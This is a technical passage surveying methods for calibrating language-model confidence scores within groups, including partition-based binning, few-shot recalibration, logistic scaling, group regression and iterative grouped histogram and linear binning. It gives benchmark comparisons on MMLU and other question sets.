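The most detailed study of a partition for language model answers is by Manggala and colleagues. They define a function β that assigns every question-and-answer pair to one of finitely many cells, and call a score QA-calibrated if

E[ Y | f(X) = p, β(X) = s ] = p for every score p and every cell s.

The error measure is the average absolute gap between score and accuracy over all cells and levels, so an error of 0.20 means that scores differ from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

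DistilBERT, a small text encoder, first represents each question and answer pair as 768 numbers. A kd-tree then divides the pairs into cells by splitting them at the median of the first number, splitting each half at the median of the second, and so on. A tree of depth d has up to 2^d cells of similar size. In one tree of depth 7, the sampled pairs from one cell were about water, those from another were about animals, and those from a third seemed to share only the form of the question. That tree used only seven of the 768 numbers, one per level. Pairs outside the range of the data used to build the tree get a general correction instead.

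Within each cell, the basic method sorts the labelled pairs by score and cuts them into bins of roughly equal size. A new answer receives the share correct in its bin. This works poorly when a cell has few labels, so Manggala and colleagues also propose a variant that first fits a curve to half of the calibration data:

log-odds of being correct = (B₀ + Uₛ) + (B₁ + Vₛ) · f(X).

B₀ and B₁ are common to all cells, while Uₛ and Vₛ let cell s have its own level and slope. Fitting pulls Uₛ and Vₛ towards zero, most strongly in cells with few labels, so a small cell mostly follows the common curve. This is called partial pooling. The method then bins the other half of the data within each cell and averages the curve's probabilities instead of the labels, because the labels are noisier.

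They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the gap in every cell and at every score is at most

ε = √( ln(2N / (bα)) / (2(b − 1)) ) + ν,

where N is the number of calibration pairs, b is the minimum number per bin and ν is a limit on the error in the labels or fitted probabilities. If ν is zero, a gap of at most 0.10 takes about 300 pairs per bin when N is 1,000 and about 500 when N is 20,000. That is far more than the 64 computed above for a ten-point gap, because the guarantee covers all bins at once and any accuracy.

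Current question sets are too small for the guarantee to allow anything but coarse groups. MMLU provided about 8,300 pairs for fitting. With α at 0.01, the formula requires about 420 pairs per bin, which allows 20 bins, for example four cells with five levels each. Requiring a gap of at most 0.05 leaves six bins. Imperfect labels increase the number of pairs needed. With ν at 0.10, reaching a total error of 0.15 takes more than 1,000 pairs per bin instead of 250.

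The experiments used two language models, Mistral and Gemma, which stated their confidence as a number or a phrase. Llama 3.1 decided whether each answer agreed with the reference answer, so the results describe calibration to Llama 3.1's judgement. Manggala and colleagues used 20% of each question set to build the tree, 60% to fit the correction, 10% to choose settings and 10% for testing, and repeated this with eight random splits. The table shows the error for Mistral when it stated its confidence as a number.

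| Question set | Pairs | Platt scaling | Binning, no cells | Binning in cells | Curve per cell, then binning | One curve, then binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4,835 | 0.282 | 0.447 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.225 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.270 | 0.409 | 0.242 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| SciQ | 11,609 | 0.228 | 0.458 | 0.262 | 0.203 | 0.182 |
| MMLU | 13,869 | 0.258 | 0.352 | 0.197 | 0.149 | 0.160 |
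| BigBench | 20,320 | 0.208 | 0.351 | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.134 |

Binning in cells without a curve did worse than Platt scaling on OpenBookQA and SciQ, although Platt scaling ignores the cells. With a curve per cell, the method beat Platt scaling on all five sets, but the remaining misses of 13 to 23 points are still large. (Some of that is noise from small test cells.)

The results in the last column cast doubt on how much the cells contributed. That version amounts to Platt scaling with the results averaged over small bins. It uses the labels only to fit one common curve, so it cannot adjust for the model being more accurate in one cell than in another. It still had the lowest error on the three smallest question sets. Its advantage over Platt scaling there cannot come from correcting cells separately, and may have more to do with rounding and the way the error is measured. Neither plain binning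 nor Platt scaling uses cells, yet plain binning did much worse, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing different kinds of method here.

Fitting a separate curve for each cell did help on MMLU, and on BigBench with Gemma and verbal phrases it lowered the error from 0.193 to 0.142. These are the two largest datasets and probably the most varied, so the experiment does not show whether size or variety made the difference. How the cells were built mattered little on OpenBookQA, where the error with a curve per cell stayed between 0.232 and 0.246 when Manggala and colleagues changed the encoder, the clustering method, or both.

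They also tested selective answering, in which the system shows an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. They moved the threshold from 0 to 1, measured the accuracy of the answers shown, and took the area under the curve. For Mistral on MMLU, again with numbers, the area was 0.306 with a curve per cell, 0.255 with raw scores and 0.126 with Platt scaling. Raw scores were sometimes best on other sets. For Gemma on SciQ, the area was 0.421 with raw scores and 0.386 with the best grouped method.

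However, the comparison with Platt scaling is misleading. A Platt curve that rises with the score keeps the answers in the same order, so a user who accepts the top-scoring half gets the same answers before and after scaling. The area still fell by half, so this measure must also improve when scores spread out towards 1. Manggala and colleagues used this measure to choose the depth of the tree, so their finding that the best depth was never zero is only weak evidence that selective answering needs cells.

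### Inferring the context from a session

A system can also make its scores specific without fixed groups. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, suggest using the first few prompts of a user's session to infer what kind of questions the user asks. Someone who begins with abstract algebra will probably continue with it, so the system can choose a correction for that subject.

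A separate language model with 7 billion parameters makes the correction. It takes 20 unlabeled prompts and predicts a precision curve, which gives the share correct among all answers that score *above* each threshold. The researchers preferred this to an ordinary calibration curve because it does not depend on a choice of bins, and counting converts one into the other. For example, if 85% of the 100 answers above 0.70 are correct and 90% of the 60 answers above 0.80 are, then 85 − 54 = 31 of the 40 answers in between are correct, or about 78%.

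Training this model requires labels, but they can come from other users' questions. Li and colleagues created 20,000 artificial slices by mixing labelled domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They then trained the model to predict each slice's true curve from a sample of its prompts, penalising overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates.

The main test was to pick a threshold above which at least 90% of answers would be correct. It used PaLM2-Large on 2,000 new slices, each a mixture of MMLU subjects. With 20 unlabelled prompts from each slice, a model trained on many other slices succeeded in 85% of the slices. With five prompts, it succeeded in 81%. Using a single curve for all slices succeeded in 64%, and using a curve computed from the 20 prompts with their correct labels succeeded in 47%.

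The improvement in calibration was smaller.

| Expected calibration error | Raw | One temperature for all | Few-shot recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI (15 languages) | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.045 |

For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, the raw scores were still better in 38% of the slices. On XNLI domains absent from training, the method met the 90% target in 74% of slices, compared with 63% for a single curve. All these tests used multiple-choice questions or sentence classification, and Li and colleagues say the method cannot handle open-ended answers.

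Few-shot recalibration does not guarantee calibration for any named group. The same answer with the same initial score can receive different confidence scores in two sessions, depending on what else the users asked. If a mathematician asks one medical question after 20 about algebra, the system will apply a correction for algebra to the medical answer. A service that needs calibrated scores on medical questions therefore still needs medicine as a group.

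Later work pursues parts of the idea. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts, so it needs no domain labels or fixed groups. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes a correction that uses no labels or auxiliary model. But *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) warns against trusting label-free recalibration too much, which it tested only on multiple-choice confidence in one model family.

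When labels are few, a single overall correction may be safer than separate corrections for each group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result by Li and Yang that fitting a temperature or a Platt curve to about 50 labelled examples from a new distribution recovers most of the lost calibration. That is plausible for an overall correction with one or two parameters. Fifty labels would not be enough to correct several groups, because if the model is right 80% of the time, they estimate even its overall accuracy with a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

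### What to do with a small group

A service will usually end up with some groups that have too few labels. The following order keeps as much detail as the labels support:

1. Decide which gap matters, d, and compute the labels needed, 4p(1 − p)/d², where p is the expected accuracy.
2. If a group has enough labels overall but not at each level, reduce the levels to three, or correct only its average.
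3. If it has too few even for that, merge it with a group that has a similar meaning and errors in the same direction. Choose the merger before looking at the labels that will test it.
4. If no merger makes sense, pool the group partially with a broader one.
5. Drop a group that nobody relies on if it does not improve the Brier score on fresh answers.

Merging groups can hide the errors they were meant to reveal. With LLaMA3, for example, a single group for all languages other than English would have hidden such errors.

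Partial pooling estimates a group's gap as a weighted average of the group's own measured gap and the gap in the broader group. If true gaps typically differ by about five percentage points between groups and accuracy is near 80%, the group's own gap should get a weight of n/(n + 64), where n is the number of labels in the group. The weight is 11% with eight labels, 50% with 64 and 80% with 256.

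The last step applies only to groups that Fedorova and colleagues would call internally important. An externally important group should stay on the list even if it is small, because people will keep relying on its scores. Keeping it is most clearly justified when a wrong answer could injure someone and nobody else is likely to catch the mistake. Such a group also needs its own error limit, because the usual definition of multicalibration allows larger errors in smaller groups, and the fitting procedure may stop before correcting them.

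The medical service had only 45 graded answers about children's doses. They had a score of 0.80, but only 60% were correct. With 45 labels, two standard errors are 12 points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be noise. In each of the broader groups, medicines and children, 70% of answers were correct, and partial pooling would give a score of about 0.66. Since overconfidence is the more dangerous error here, the staff could use 0.60 until they have graded more answers.

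Four of the eight answers in Haitian Creole were correct, but pooling would lower their score only from 0.80 to 0.77, a figure that mostly reflects answers in other languages. The staff should keep the group but withhold its score until they have graded another 56 answers, since a total of 64 is enough to reveal a gap of ten points.

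## Fitting the correction

Fitting a correction requires an initial score for every answer, a list of groups and a set of graded answers. It produces a rule that turns the initial score of a new answer into a more accurate one. A rule can consist of anything from two numbers to hundreds of steps, but more complex rules are not always more accurate.

### The initial score

Any number that tends to be higher for correct answers can serve as the initial score. Four kinds are common.

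| Initial score | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | Probabilities of the next token | One short call |
| Average token likelihood | Probability of every token in the answer | None, if recorded while the model writes |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more full answers, plus a way to match them |

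The first score comes from asking a model whether the answer is correct, then dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The model that judges the answer need not be the one that wrote it, so an open model can score a closed model's answers. Some services return only the most probable tokens. Fedorova and colleagues used the top 20, assigned zero probability to "True" or "False" if it was not among them, and treated the score as missing if both were absent.

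Average token likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It takes almost no extra computation, but one doubtful token may barely lower the score of a long answer. If a model writes 20 tokens, giving 19 of them a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.89, even if the doubtful token is the year the reader asked for. For multiple-choice questions, a more direct score is the largest share any option has of the total probability given to the options.

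Stated confidence can be used even when a model is available only through a chat window, but it can be very inaccurate. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) used it for a language model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The paper measured log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. On the three largest of five datasets, the stated confidence had a log loss between 0.73 and 0.76, worse than the 0.69 from always giving a score of ½. Fitting a single curve lowered all three losses to 0.63 or 0.64.

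Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the one being scored. With five repeats, measuring it requires about six times as much compute as generating a single answer, and the result can have only six values. Someone also has to decide when two answers match, which is easy when the answer is a year but hard when it is a paragraph.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared all these kinds of methods except the "True" probability, using the score as the probability that generated code was secure. The models' average overconfidence was almost equal to their expected calibration error, so nearly all the error was overconfidence. In that case, lowering every score can remove much of the error without dividing the outputs into groups.

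### Two corrections that ignore groups

Histogram binning rounds each score to a level, then replaces it with the fraction of graded answers at that level that were correct. This makes the scores perfectly calibrated on the graded answers, whatever the shape of the original miscalibration. However, it needs enough labels at every level, and it loses any information in the differences between scores that round to the same value.

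Logistic scaling fits a curve with two parameters:

log-odds of the new score = a + b · (log-odds of the initial score),

where the log-odds of p are ln( p / (1 − p) ). The parameter a moves all the scores up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.38. Detommaso and colleagues choose a and b to minimise the Brier score, whereas Platt scaling, the older version, minimises log loss. Temperature scaling keeps a at zero and fits only b. Because there are so few parameters, a small calibration set is enough, but the curve can't correct a score that is too high at 0.60, right at 0.70 and too high again at 0.80.

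### Regression on group membership

The simplest way to use groups is to give each one its own adjustment:

new score = initial score + Σ λ_g · g(x), summed over the groups g.

A Spanish question about law gets the adjustment for Spanish plus the adjustment for law. The fitting procedure sets all the λ jointly to minimise the Brier score on the graded answers.

At the minimum, the derivative of the Brier score with respect to each λ_g is zero. That derivative is −2 · E[ g(X) · (Y − new score) ], which is zero exactly when the average error in group g is zero. This holds for every group at once, however much the groups overlap, so the regression yields multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues note that the number of labels needed grows only as 1/α², where α is the permitted error.

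The logistic version adds the adjustments to the log-odds, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. The linear version can produce a score such as 1.04, which has to be cut back to 1. The logistic version is fitted by minimising log loss, which leads to the same condition on the group averages. If the software penalises large adjustments, as many regression packages do by default, the averages match only approximately.

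Since regression balances only averages, it leaves alone the medical score from the earlier example, in which 50% of the answers at 0.60 and 90% of those at 0.80 were correct. Gopalan and colleagues define a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, and the next one up would catch this error. It multiplies each error by the score before averaging, which for medicine gives

½ · ( 0.60 × (−0.10) + 0.80 × 0.10 ) = 0.01

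instead of zero. They prove that a score meeting this condition in every group can't be overconfident within any of them, in the sense of being more spread out than the true probabilities. A regression can get closer to it by fitting a slope as well as an adjustment for each group.

### Iterative grouped histogram binning

Iterative grouped histogram binning (IGHB) is a version of the procedure that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced. It corrects one group at one score level at a time:

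1. Round all scores to a grid with steps of about α, the tolerance.
2. For each group, multiply its calibration error (gASCE) by its share of all pairs. Stop if no group exceeds α.
3. Otherwise, for every group and score level, multiply the share of pairs there by the squared bias. Choose the combination with the largest product.
4. Add the bias to the score of every pair in that combination, round again, and return to step 2.

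The product in step 3, the value of the patch, equals the fall in the Brier score. Moving the patch's score from p to the share correct, q, removes the squared bias (p − q)² in the decomposition given at the start and leaves the variance unchanged. Pairs outside the patch keep their scores, so the overall Brier score falls by (p − q)² times the patch's share of pairs.

Suppose a model answers four equally common kinds of question, and every answer gets a confidence score of 0.7. The groups are medical questions, numerical questions and all questions.

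| Invented figures | Medical and numerical | Medical only | Numerical only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share correct | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

IGHB can first patch the medical answers, the numerical answers or all answers. The medical answers are split evenly between the two medical cells, so 60% are correct and the bias is −0.1. Half of all pairs are medical, so that patch is worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The numerical answers are 50% correct, and patching them is worth 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020. Across all answers, 65% are correct, and the patch is worth 0.0025. IGHB starts with the numerical answers because that patch is worth the most.

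| Patch | Value | Medical and numerical | Medical only | Numerical only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical at 0.7: lower to 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything at 0.7: raise to 0.8 | 0.0050 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Medical at 0.5: lower to 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Numerical at 0.5: raise to 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

After four patches, every score equals the share of outputs that are correct. The values add up to 0.030, and the Brier score falls by the same amount, from 0.230 to 0.200.

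The second patch shows why the procedure has to recompute the biases after each patch. At first, 0.7 was too high on average for the answers with that score. Once the numerical answers had moved to another score, 0.7 was too low for the rest.

IGHB also found the right score for questions that are both medical and numerical, although that combination was not on the list. After the first patch, a score of 0.5 meant that a question was numerical, so the medical questions with that score were the ones in both groups. This can't happen when all the errors cancel at the start, as they did for the questions about French and English law, because then there is no first patch to separate the answers.

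On the same data, histogram binning without groups assigns every answer a confidence of 0.65, which lowers the Brier score only to 0.2275. Linear regression assigns 0.45, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.85, in the order of the table. Its average confidence is right in every group, but each cell is off by 0.05. Its Brier score is 0.2025, so regression achieves 92% of the possible improvement in one step.

The tolerance α determines when IGHB stops. With α at 0.003, it would stop after the second patch, because the largest remaining group error, weighted by the group's share, is 0.0025. Questions that are both medical and numerical would keep a score of 0.5, although only 40% of those answers are correct.

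### Applying the patches to new answers

For a new answer, the system starts with the initial score and goes through the saved patches in order, applying each one only if the answer is in that patch's group and its current score is at that patch's level. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode leaves out this list of patches, and that the correction can't be used on new data without it.

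The order of the patches matters. In the example, the score for a question that is both medical and numerical goes from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.4. Swapping the last two patches would move the score from 0.5 to 0.6, the medical patch would no longer apply, and the score would stay at 0.6 for answers that are right 40% of the time.

### Why the procedure stops

IGHB eventually finishes, even though correcting one group can miscalibrate another, because every patch lowers the Brier score, which can't go below zero.

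While some group is outside the tolerance, its weighted error is more than α. That error is spread over about 1/α score levels, so at least one level accounts for roughly α² of it, and the best patch is worth at least that much. Rounding the scores afterwards moves each by at most α/2, which can give back at most α²/4. Detommaso and colleagues cite a proof by Roth that, with all the rounding taken into account, IGHB stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds and that T rounds give

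final Brier < initial Brier − (T − 1) · α²/4 + α.

The α at the end allows for the first rounding, which can make the score slightly worse. The limit is 1,600 rounds for a tolerance of 0.05 and four million for 0.001. These are worst cases, and the example needed four rounds.

Rounding keeps the number of levels from growing with every patch, so each level keeps enough pairs to measure. But it also discards information at each step, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) gives this repeated rounding as one reason it is hard to build a useful correction.

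### Why a patch can do harm on new answers

The guarantee that each patch lowers the Brier score holds for the answers used to fit it. On new answers, the patch contains an estimate of the share correct, and that estimate has an error of its own. If the patch rests on n labels, its average effect on new answers in the same combination is to lower the squared error by

(p − q)² − q(1 − q)/n.

The second term is the squared standard error. If q is 0.80 and the true gap is 0.05, the patch leaves the average squared error unchanged with 64 labels and raises it by 0.0055 with 20.

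IGHB adds to the problem by choosing the combination that looks worst calibrated. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated at 0.80 in 200 separate cells, each with 20 labels. By chance alone, the largest apparent gap will typically be 0.25 or more, and IGHB will adjust that cell first, even though it needs no correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes how each step of the original procedure reduces the loss but makes the predictor more complex. When labels are limited, a complex predictor can fit the noise.

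### Iterative grouped linear binning

Detommaso and colleagues designed iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB) to reduce this overfitting. It differs from IGHB in three ways.

The bins are larger, so a patch can cover all the answers in a group that score at most 0.40, for example, or all those that score at least 0.40. In theory, this doesn't weaken the requirement, because if the average error is zero among the answers below every possible cut-off, it is also zero among the answers between any two cut-offs. (The proof assumes that calibration is exact and that the share of correct answers changes smoothly with the score.) In the medical example, the errors cancel when averaged over all scores, but the bias is −0.10 among answers scoring at most 0.60, so the procedure can still find it.

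A larger bin contains many different scores, so adding the same number to all of them may not make sense. IGLB therefore fits a logistic scaling curve within the bin, which lets a patch stretch or compress the scores as well as shift them.

The third change is early stopping. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the graded answers into a fitting set and a validation set.
2. For every group and cut-off, measure the bias among answers at or below the cut-off and among those at or above it. Choose the set with the largest product of size and squared bias.
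3. Stop if this set contains less than a minimum share of the answers.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the set.
5. Check the Brier score on the validation set. If it hasn't fallen, discard the patch and stop.
6. Otherwise keep the patch, round the scores, and return to step 2.

Nothing in this list checks the tolerance, so IGLB can stop while some groups are still badly miscalibrated, and the theorem about IGHB no longer guarantees that the result is multicalibrated. Early stopping also ends the run at the first unhelpful patch, even if a later one would have helped. The trade-off still seems worthwhile in practice. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found the theoretical stopping rule for IGHB too conservative and also replaced it with early stopping.

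Detommaso and colleagues tested two of the changes separately. On MMLU, IGHB had a Brier score of 0.2517. Larger bins alone lowered it to 0.2269, close to IGLB's 0.2254. Linear patches alone raised it to 0.2597, and they worsened results on five of the six question sets. This makes sense because the answers in an ordinary bin all have nearly the same score, which gives no basis for fitting a slope. They did not test early stopping by itself.

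### The first test on language models

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply these methods to language models. They used six question sets and four open models from 2022 and 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters: StableBeluga-13B, Mistral-7B, Bloomz-7B and the much smaller Flan-T5-base. They fitted the corrections on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

Five of the six question sets supply several possible answers to each question, and the researchers treated the answer with the highest initial score as the model's own. For the sixth, TriviaQA, a model wrote four answers to each question. The researchers marked these by how many words they shared with the answer key, and again used the one with the highest initial score. Picking the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high, which may partly explain why the raw scores did so badly.

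The main results use the probability of "True" as the initial score and clusters of similar questions as the groups. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models. "Regression" is the logistic version.

| Question set | Raw | Histogram binning | Logistic scaling | Regression on groups | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.3242 | 0.2444 | 0.2459 | 0.2432 | 0.2588 | 0.2416 |
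| MMLU | 0.3045 | 0.2300 | 0.2281 | 0.2239 | 0.2517 | 0.2254 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2608 | 0.2357 | 0.2360 | 0.2354 | 0.2517 | 0.2360 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.4762 | 0.2043 | 0.2036 | 0.2047 | 0.3051 | 0.2016 |
| MathQA | 0.3767 | 0.1728 | 0.1727 | 0.1728 | 0.1898 | 0.1727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.2802 | 0.2026 | 0.2008 | 0.1976 | 0.2078 | 0.1974 |

The raw scores were worse on every set than a constant score of ½, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Any correction helped a lot, but using groups added little. On MMLU, logistic scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.3045 to 0.2281 with a single curve, about 97% of the improvement from IGLB, which lowered it to 0.2254. The best grouped method beat the best ungrouped one by at most 0.0042, also on MMLU, and by 0.0003 on OpenBookQA.

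On MathQA, a method can get a good Brier score without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Detommaso and colleagues also counted how often a score above or below ½ correctly indicated whether an answer was right. On MathQA, this happened 77.79% of the time for all four methods other than IGHB. Calling every answer wrong would give the same result if 22% of the answers were right, and a constant score of 0.22 would then have a Brier score of 0.173. The corrected scores on this set apparently carried almost no information about which answers were right, so no choice of algorithm could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

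Plain IGHB was worse than both ungrouped methods on all six sets. Detommaso and colleagues conclude that it overfits, and the success of larger bins supports this. But stopping too soon may also have contributed. With average token likelihood as the initial score, thresholding IGHB's scores at ½ gave the same accuracy as thresholding the raw scores on MMLU, OpenBookQA and MathQA, to four decimal places. A correction that had fitted a lot of noise would probably have moved some answers across the threshold.

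Regression and IGLB performed similarly. Across the six sets and three kinds of initial score, regression had the lower Brier score ten times and IGLB seven times, with one tie. Most of the differences were tiny.

The initial score seemed to matter more than the algorithm. With IGLB on MMLU, the Brier score was 0.2254 starting from the probability of "True", 0.2183 from average token likelihood, and 0.2068 from comparing the multiple-choice options. The difference between the first and last is about seven times IGLB's improvement over a single curve. These Brier scores aren't entirely comparable, because changing the initial score also changed which answers the models picked.

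### The audit on MMLU's own subjects

The medicine result mentioned earlier used topics assigned by a language model as the groups. It comes from an audit of 16 broad subjects based on MMLU's own labels. The audit tests whether calibrating on imperfect groups also keeps scores calibrated on the real ones. The table gives the group calibration error for some of the subjects, again averaged over the four models.

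| Subject | Raw | Histogram binning | Logistic scaling | Regression on groups | IGHB | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1263 | 0.0477 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0.0422 | 0.0085 |
| Security | 0.1492 | 0.0329 | 0.0377 | 0.0377 | 0.0845 | 0.0237 |
| Social science | 0.0707 | 0.0226 | 0.0204 | 0.0203 | 0.0296 | 0.0127 |
| Political science | 0.0793 | 0.0223 | 0.0473 | 0.0474 | 0.0425 | 0.0439 |
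| Religion | 0.0888 | 0.0330 | 0.0678 | 0.0674 | 0.0808 | 0.0643 |
| History | 0.0240 | 0.0239 | 0.0251 | 0.0250 | 0.0178 | 0.0195 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0257 | 0.0349 | 0.0322 | 0.0321 | 0.0204 | 0.0300 |
| Mean of all 16 subjects | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

IGLB had the lowest error in ten subjects, histogram binning in four and IGHB in two. IGLB beat logistic scaling in all 16, though often by very little. The advantage was clearest in security, where the typical error fell from 0.19 with logistic scaling to 0.15 with IGLB.

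Some subjects did not improve. The error for miscellaneous questions rose under every method except IGHB, and the error for history rose slightly under logistic scaling and regression. In religion, the scores were still typically off by 0.25 after IGLB, compared with 0.30 before. Histogram binning, which uses no groups, did better there, so the model-assigned topics were of little help.

Regression on groups performed almost the same as logistic scaling, differing by at most 0.0004 in any subject. Either the average error hardly differed between the assigned topics once a curve had been fitted, or the assignments were too noisy to show any difference. IGLB used the same topics but could also correct particular ranges of scores, which may explain its small advantage.

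### Which algorithm to try first

Logistic (Platt) scaling on all graded answers is the natural baseline, since it takes minutes to fit and a grouped method is worth using only if it does better. Even so, the baseline may not help. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* found, in over 24 million interactions with code editors, that a single Platt curve for all users did not consistently make confidence more useful, while personal curves could help users with enough data.

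With a few thousand graded answers, IGLB is the best grouped method to try first. It was rarely worse than logistic scaling in the original study, and Campos and colleagues found that grouped methods could clearly outperform ordinary calibration on code. With fewer graded answers, regression on groups is better because it estimates only one number per group. Its linear and logistic versions are both quick to fit, so both are worth trying.

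Plain IGHB is risky without a validation set. With one, it may do as well as IGLB. Fedorova and colleagues held back data for validation and got Brier scores of 0.112 with both methods on MMLU. On PopQA, they got 0.109 with IGHB and 0.103 with IGLB. Liu and Wu found that both patching and regression improved calibration within groups for claims in generated biographies.

None of these algorithms can make up for uninformative groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* used clusters of similar comparisons as the groups for regression and IGLB, and both methods' log loss was within 0.01 of Platt scaling's on all five datasets. If a grouped method barely beats the single curve, changing the groups or the initial score is likely to help more than changing the algorithm.

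The medical service's staff have a more basic problem. Their 1,000 graded answers all score about 0.80, so they can estimate each group's adjustment at that score but can't tell whether it also applies at 0.50. Regression would apply it there anyway. They should grade some answers from the rest of the range before fitting a correction they intend to use at all scores.

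## What carries over from tables to text

Most research on multicalibration has used tables. A bank has one row for each loan applicant, with columns for age, sex and income, and a few years later it knows whether the applicant repaid. Four things change when the row is a prompt and the text a model wrote for it:

- No column records the group. Software has to infer from the wording that a question is about medicine, and it sometimes gets this wrong.
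- The label often comes from another model, which also makes mistakes.
- An applicant has one outcome, but a prompt can have many completions, some right and some wrong.
- Nobody can list all the relevant groups in advance. The columns of a table suggest candidates, and text has no columns.

The algorithms from the previous section also run on text, since they need only scores, labels and group memberships, but it is less clear how useful their guarantees are for text.

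### Are trained models multicalibrated already?

A model that is already accurate within groups needs no correction. To check how common this is, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*

| Dataset | Examples | What the model predicts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 195,665 | Whether a Californian earns over $50,000 | Six standard types |
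| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether a client opens a term deposit | Six standard types |
| Credit Default | 30,000 | Whether a cardholder defaults | Six standard types |
| HMDA | 114,185 | Whether a lender accepts a mortgage application | Six standard types |
| MEPS | 11,079 | Whether a household makes at least ten medical visits | Six standard types |
| Civil Comments | 447,998 | Whether an online comment is toxic | DistilBERT |
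| Amazon Polarity | 399,980 | Whether a review is positive | ResNet-56 |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Hair colour in a photograph | Vision transformer, ResNet-50 |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | Whether a tissue image shows a tumour | Vision transformer, DenseNet-121 |

Most datasets had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the examples. In the tables, these included white women and married people over 60. The comments were grouped by whether crowd workers had marked them as mentioning, for example, Muslims or women, and the reviews by whether they contained a word such as "book".

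A correction needs examples that the model did not train on, which leaves fewer for training. On tables, Hansen and colleagues tried holding out from 0% to 100% of the training data. On images and text, where retraining takes longer, they tried only 0%, 20% and 40%.

They compared the uncorrected models with ordinary calibration methods, including isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. They also tried two multicalibration methods: the patching procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and a newer method based on a game between two learning algorithms. The next table gives the calibration error in the worst group for MEPS and the two text datasets.

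| Data and model | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Patching | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| MEPS, random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| MEPS, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| MEPS, support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| MEPS, decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
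| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

The first three models had an overall calibration error of about 0.02 before any correction, and no method clearly improved their worst group. On three of the other tables, multicalibration improved models like these by at most 0.01, but on the mortgage table it improved them by 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network for mortgages was most accurate with 10% of the data held out, but its worst-group error was lowest with 40% held out. Holding out 40% instead of 10% lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points.

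The other three models started out badly calibrated and seem to have gained a lot from patching, which gave all three the same error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%). The results were probably identical because the best setting held out all the training data. That left no trained model to correct, so patching started from a score of ½ for every household. So it apparently replaced the support vector machine with scores built from the groups alone. These were hardly more accurate than predicting fewer than ten visits for everyone, which has 83.1% accuracy. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement without groups.

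On toxic comments, isotonic regression also did better than either grouped method. On reviews, patching was clearly best, though accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Across the six combinations of model and dataset for images and text, patching improved the worst group in five and isotonic regression in four. These figures are for the best settings found in a wide search, and many of the settings tried did not improve on the uncorrected model.

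The two language models were small classifiers, with at most about 90 million parameters, and they generated no text. Each learned to predict the label that its score describes, which tends to make the score calibrated. A generative model learns to predict the next token, so its stated confidence need not match how often its answers are correct. The raw scores that Detommaso and colleagues measured were worse than a constant ½ on every question set. The finding that calibrated models are nearly multicalibrated therefore doesn't show that scores for generated text need no correction, though it does support trying a single curve first.

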